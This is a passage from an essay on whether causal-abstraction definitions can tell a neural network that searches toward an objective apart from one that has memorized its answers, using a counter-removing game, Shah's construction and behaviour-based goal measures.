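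But "this network searches" means that the network implements a search algorithm, so every problem about implementation also applies to the definition. In the counter-removing game from the previous section, one algorithm checks the result of removing one, two or three counters, gives a score of 1 to the move that leaves a multiple of four, and chooses the move with the highest score. This is a small search with an explicit objective. A network that has merely memorized the right move for every position it can face gives the same answers as the search, so if it meets the theorem's other assumptions, some alignment map makes the search an abstraction of it. With unrestricted maps, the definition therefore can't distinguish searching from looking up the answer, even though it mentions search in order to do so.

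We can extend this with Shah's construction. For any network with output f(x) on input x, we can define an algorithm that scores each possible output 1 if it equals f(x) and 0 otherwise, then chooses the output with the highest score. This algorithm computes f, so the network "solves the task" automatically. If the network is large enough and meets the remaining assumptions, it implements a search for the best-scoring option, and by this definition it is an optimizer. The argument lets us choose both the map and the objective freely. If we fix the objective in advance, a network counts as searching for the best-scoring options only if it chooses them, so one that plays the counter game badly does not count as searching for winning moves.

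The size requirement also rules out some searches. A step that depends on an earlier one must happen in a later layer, so an algorithm that looks ahead through 40 successive steps can't fit into a single pass through a network with 20 layers. A search that scores a few options in parallel could still fit.

Requiring the network to represent its objective doesn't help by itself. On the account that Geiger and colleagues discuss, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state could be wrong. If a state's causal role determines whether it meets these conditions, a map that lets too many algorithms count as implemented will also let too many objectives count as represented.

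A defender of the search-based definition could accept only simple maps and check that the network needs the parts they pick out. She could also test the network on a larger pile, where a search should still win but a memorized list of moves would not help. If she waits for that game before deciding, however, she is judging by the network's behaviour, and the search adds little. The definition is more useful if she can identify the search from parts the network demonstrably uses and predict the result before the game.

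Definitions based on behaviour avoid this problem. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) notes that a network's input-output pairs already form a two-variable causal model, which is itself an abstraction of the network. Sutter and colleagues keep the meanings of inputs and outputs fixed, and recoding the layers in between doesn't change what the network does when nobody intervenes. Their theorem therefore can't change a system's MEG score for a given goal, or whether the system would adapt if its actions had different effects. It also gives an observer no new way to count a lost game as a win. An observer can still choose the goal after the fact, and anyone who judges only by behaviour in the original game must reach the same verdict on the searching network and the memorizing one.
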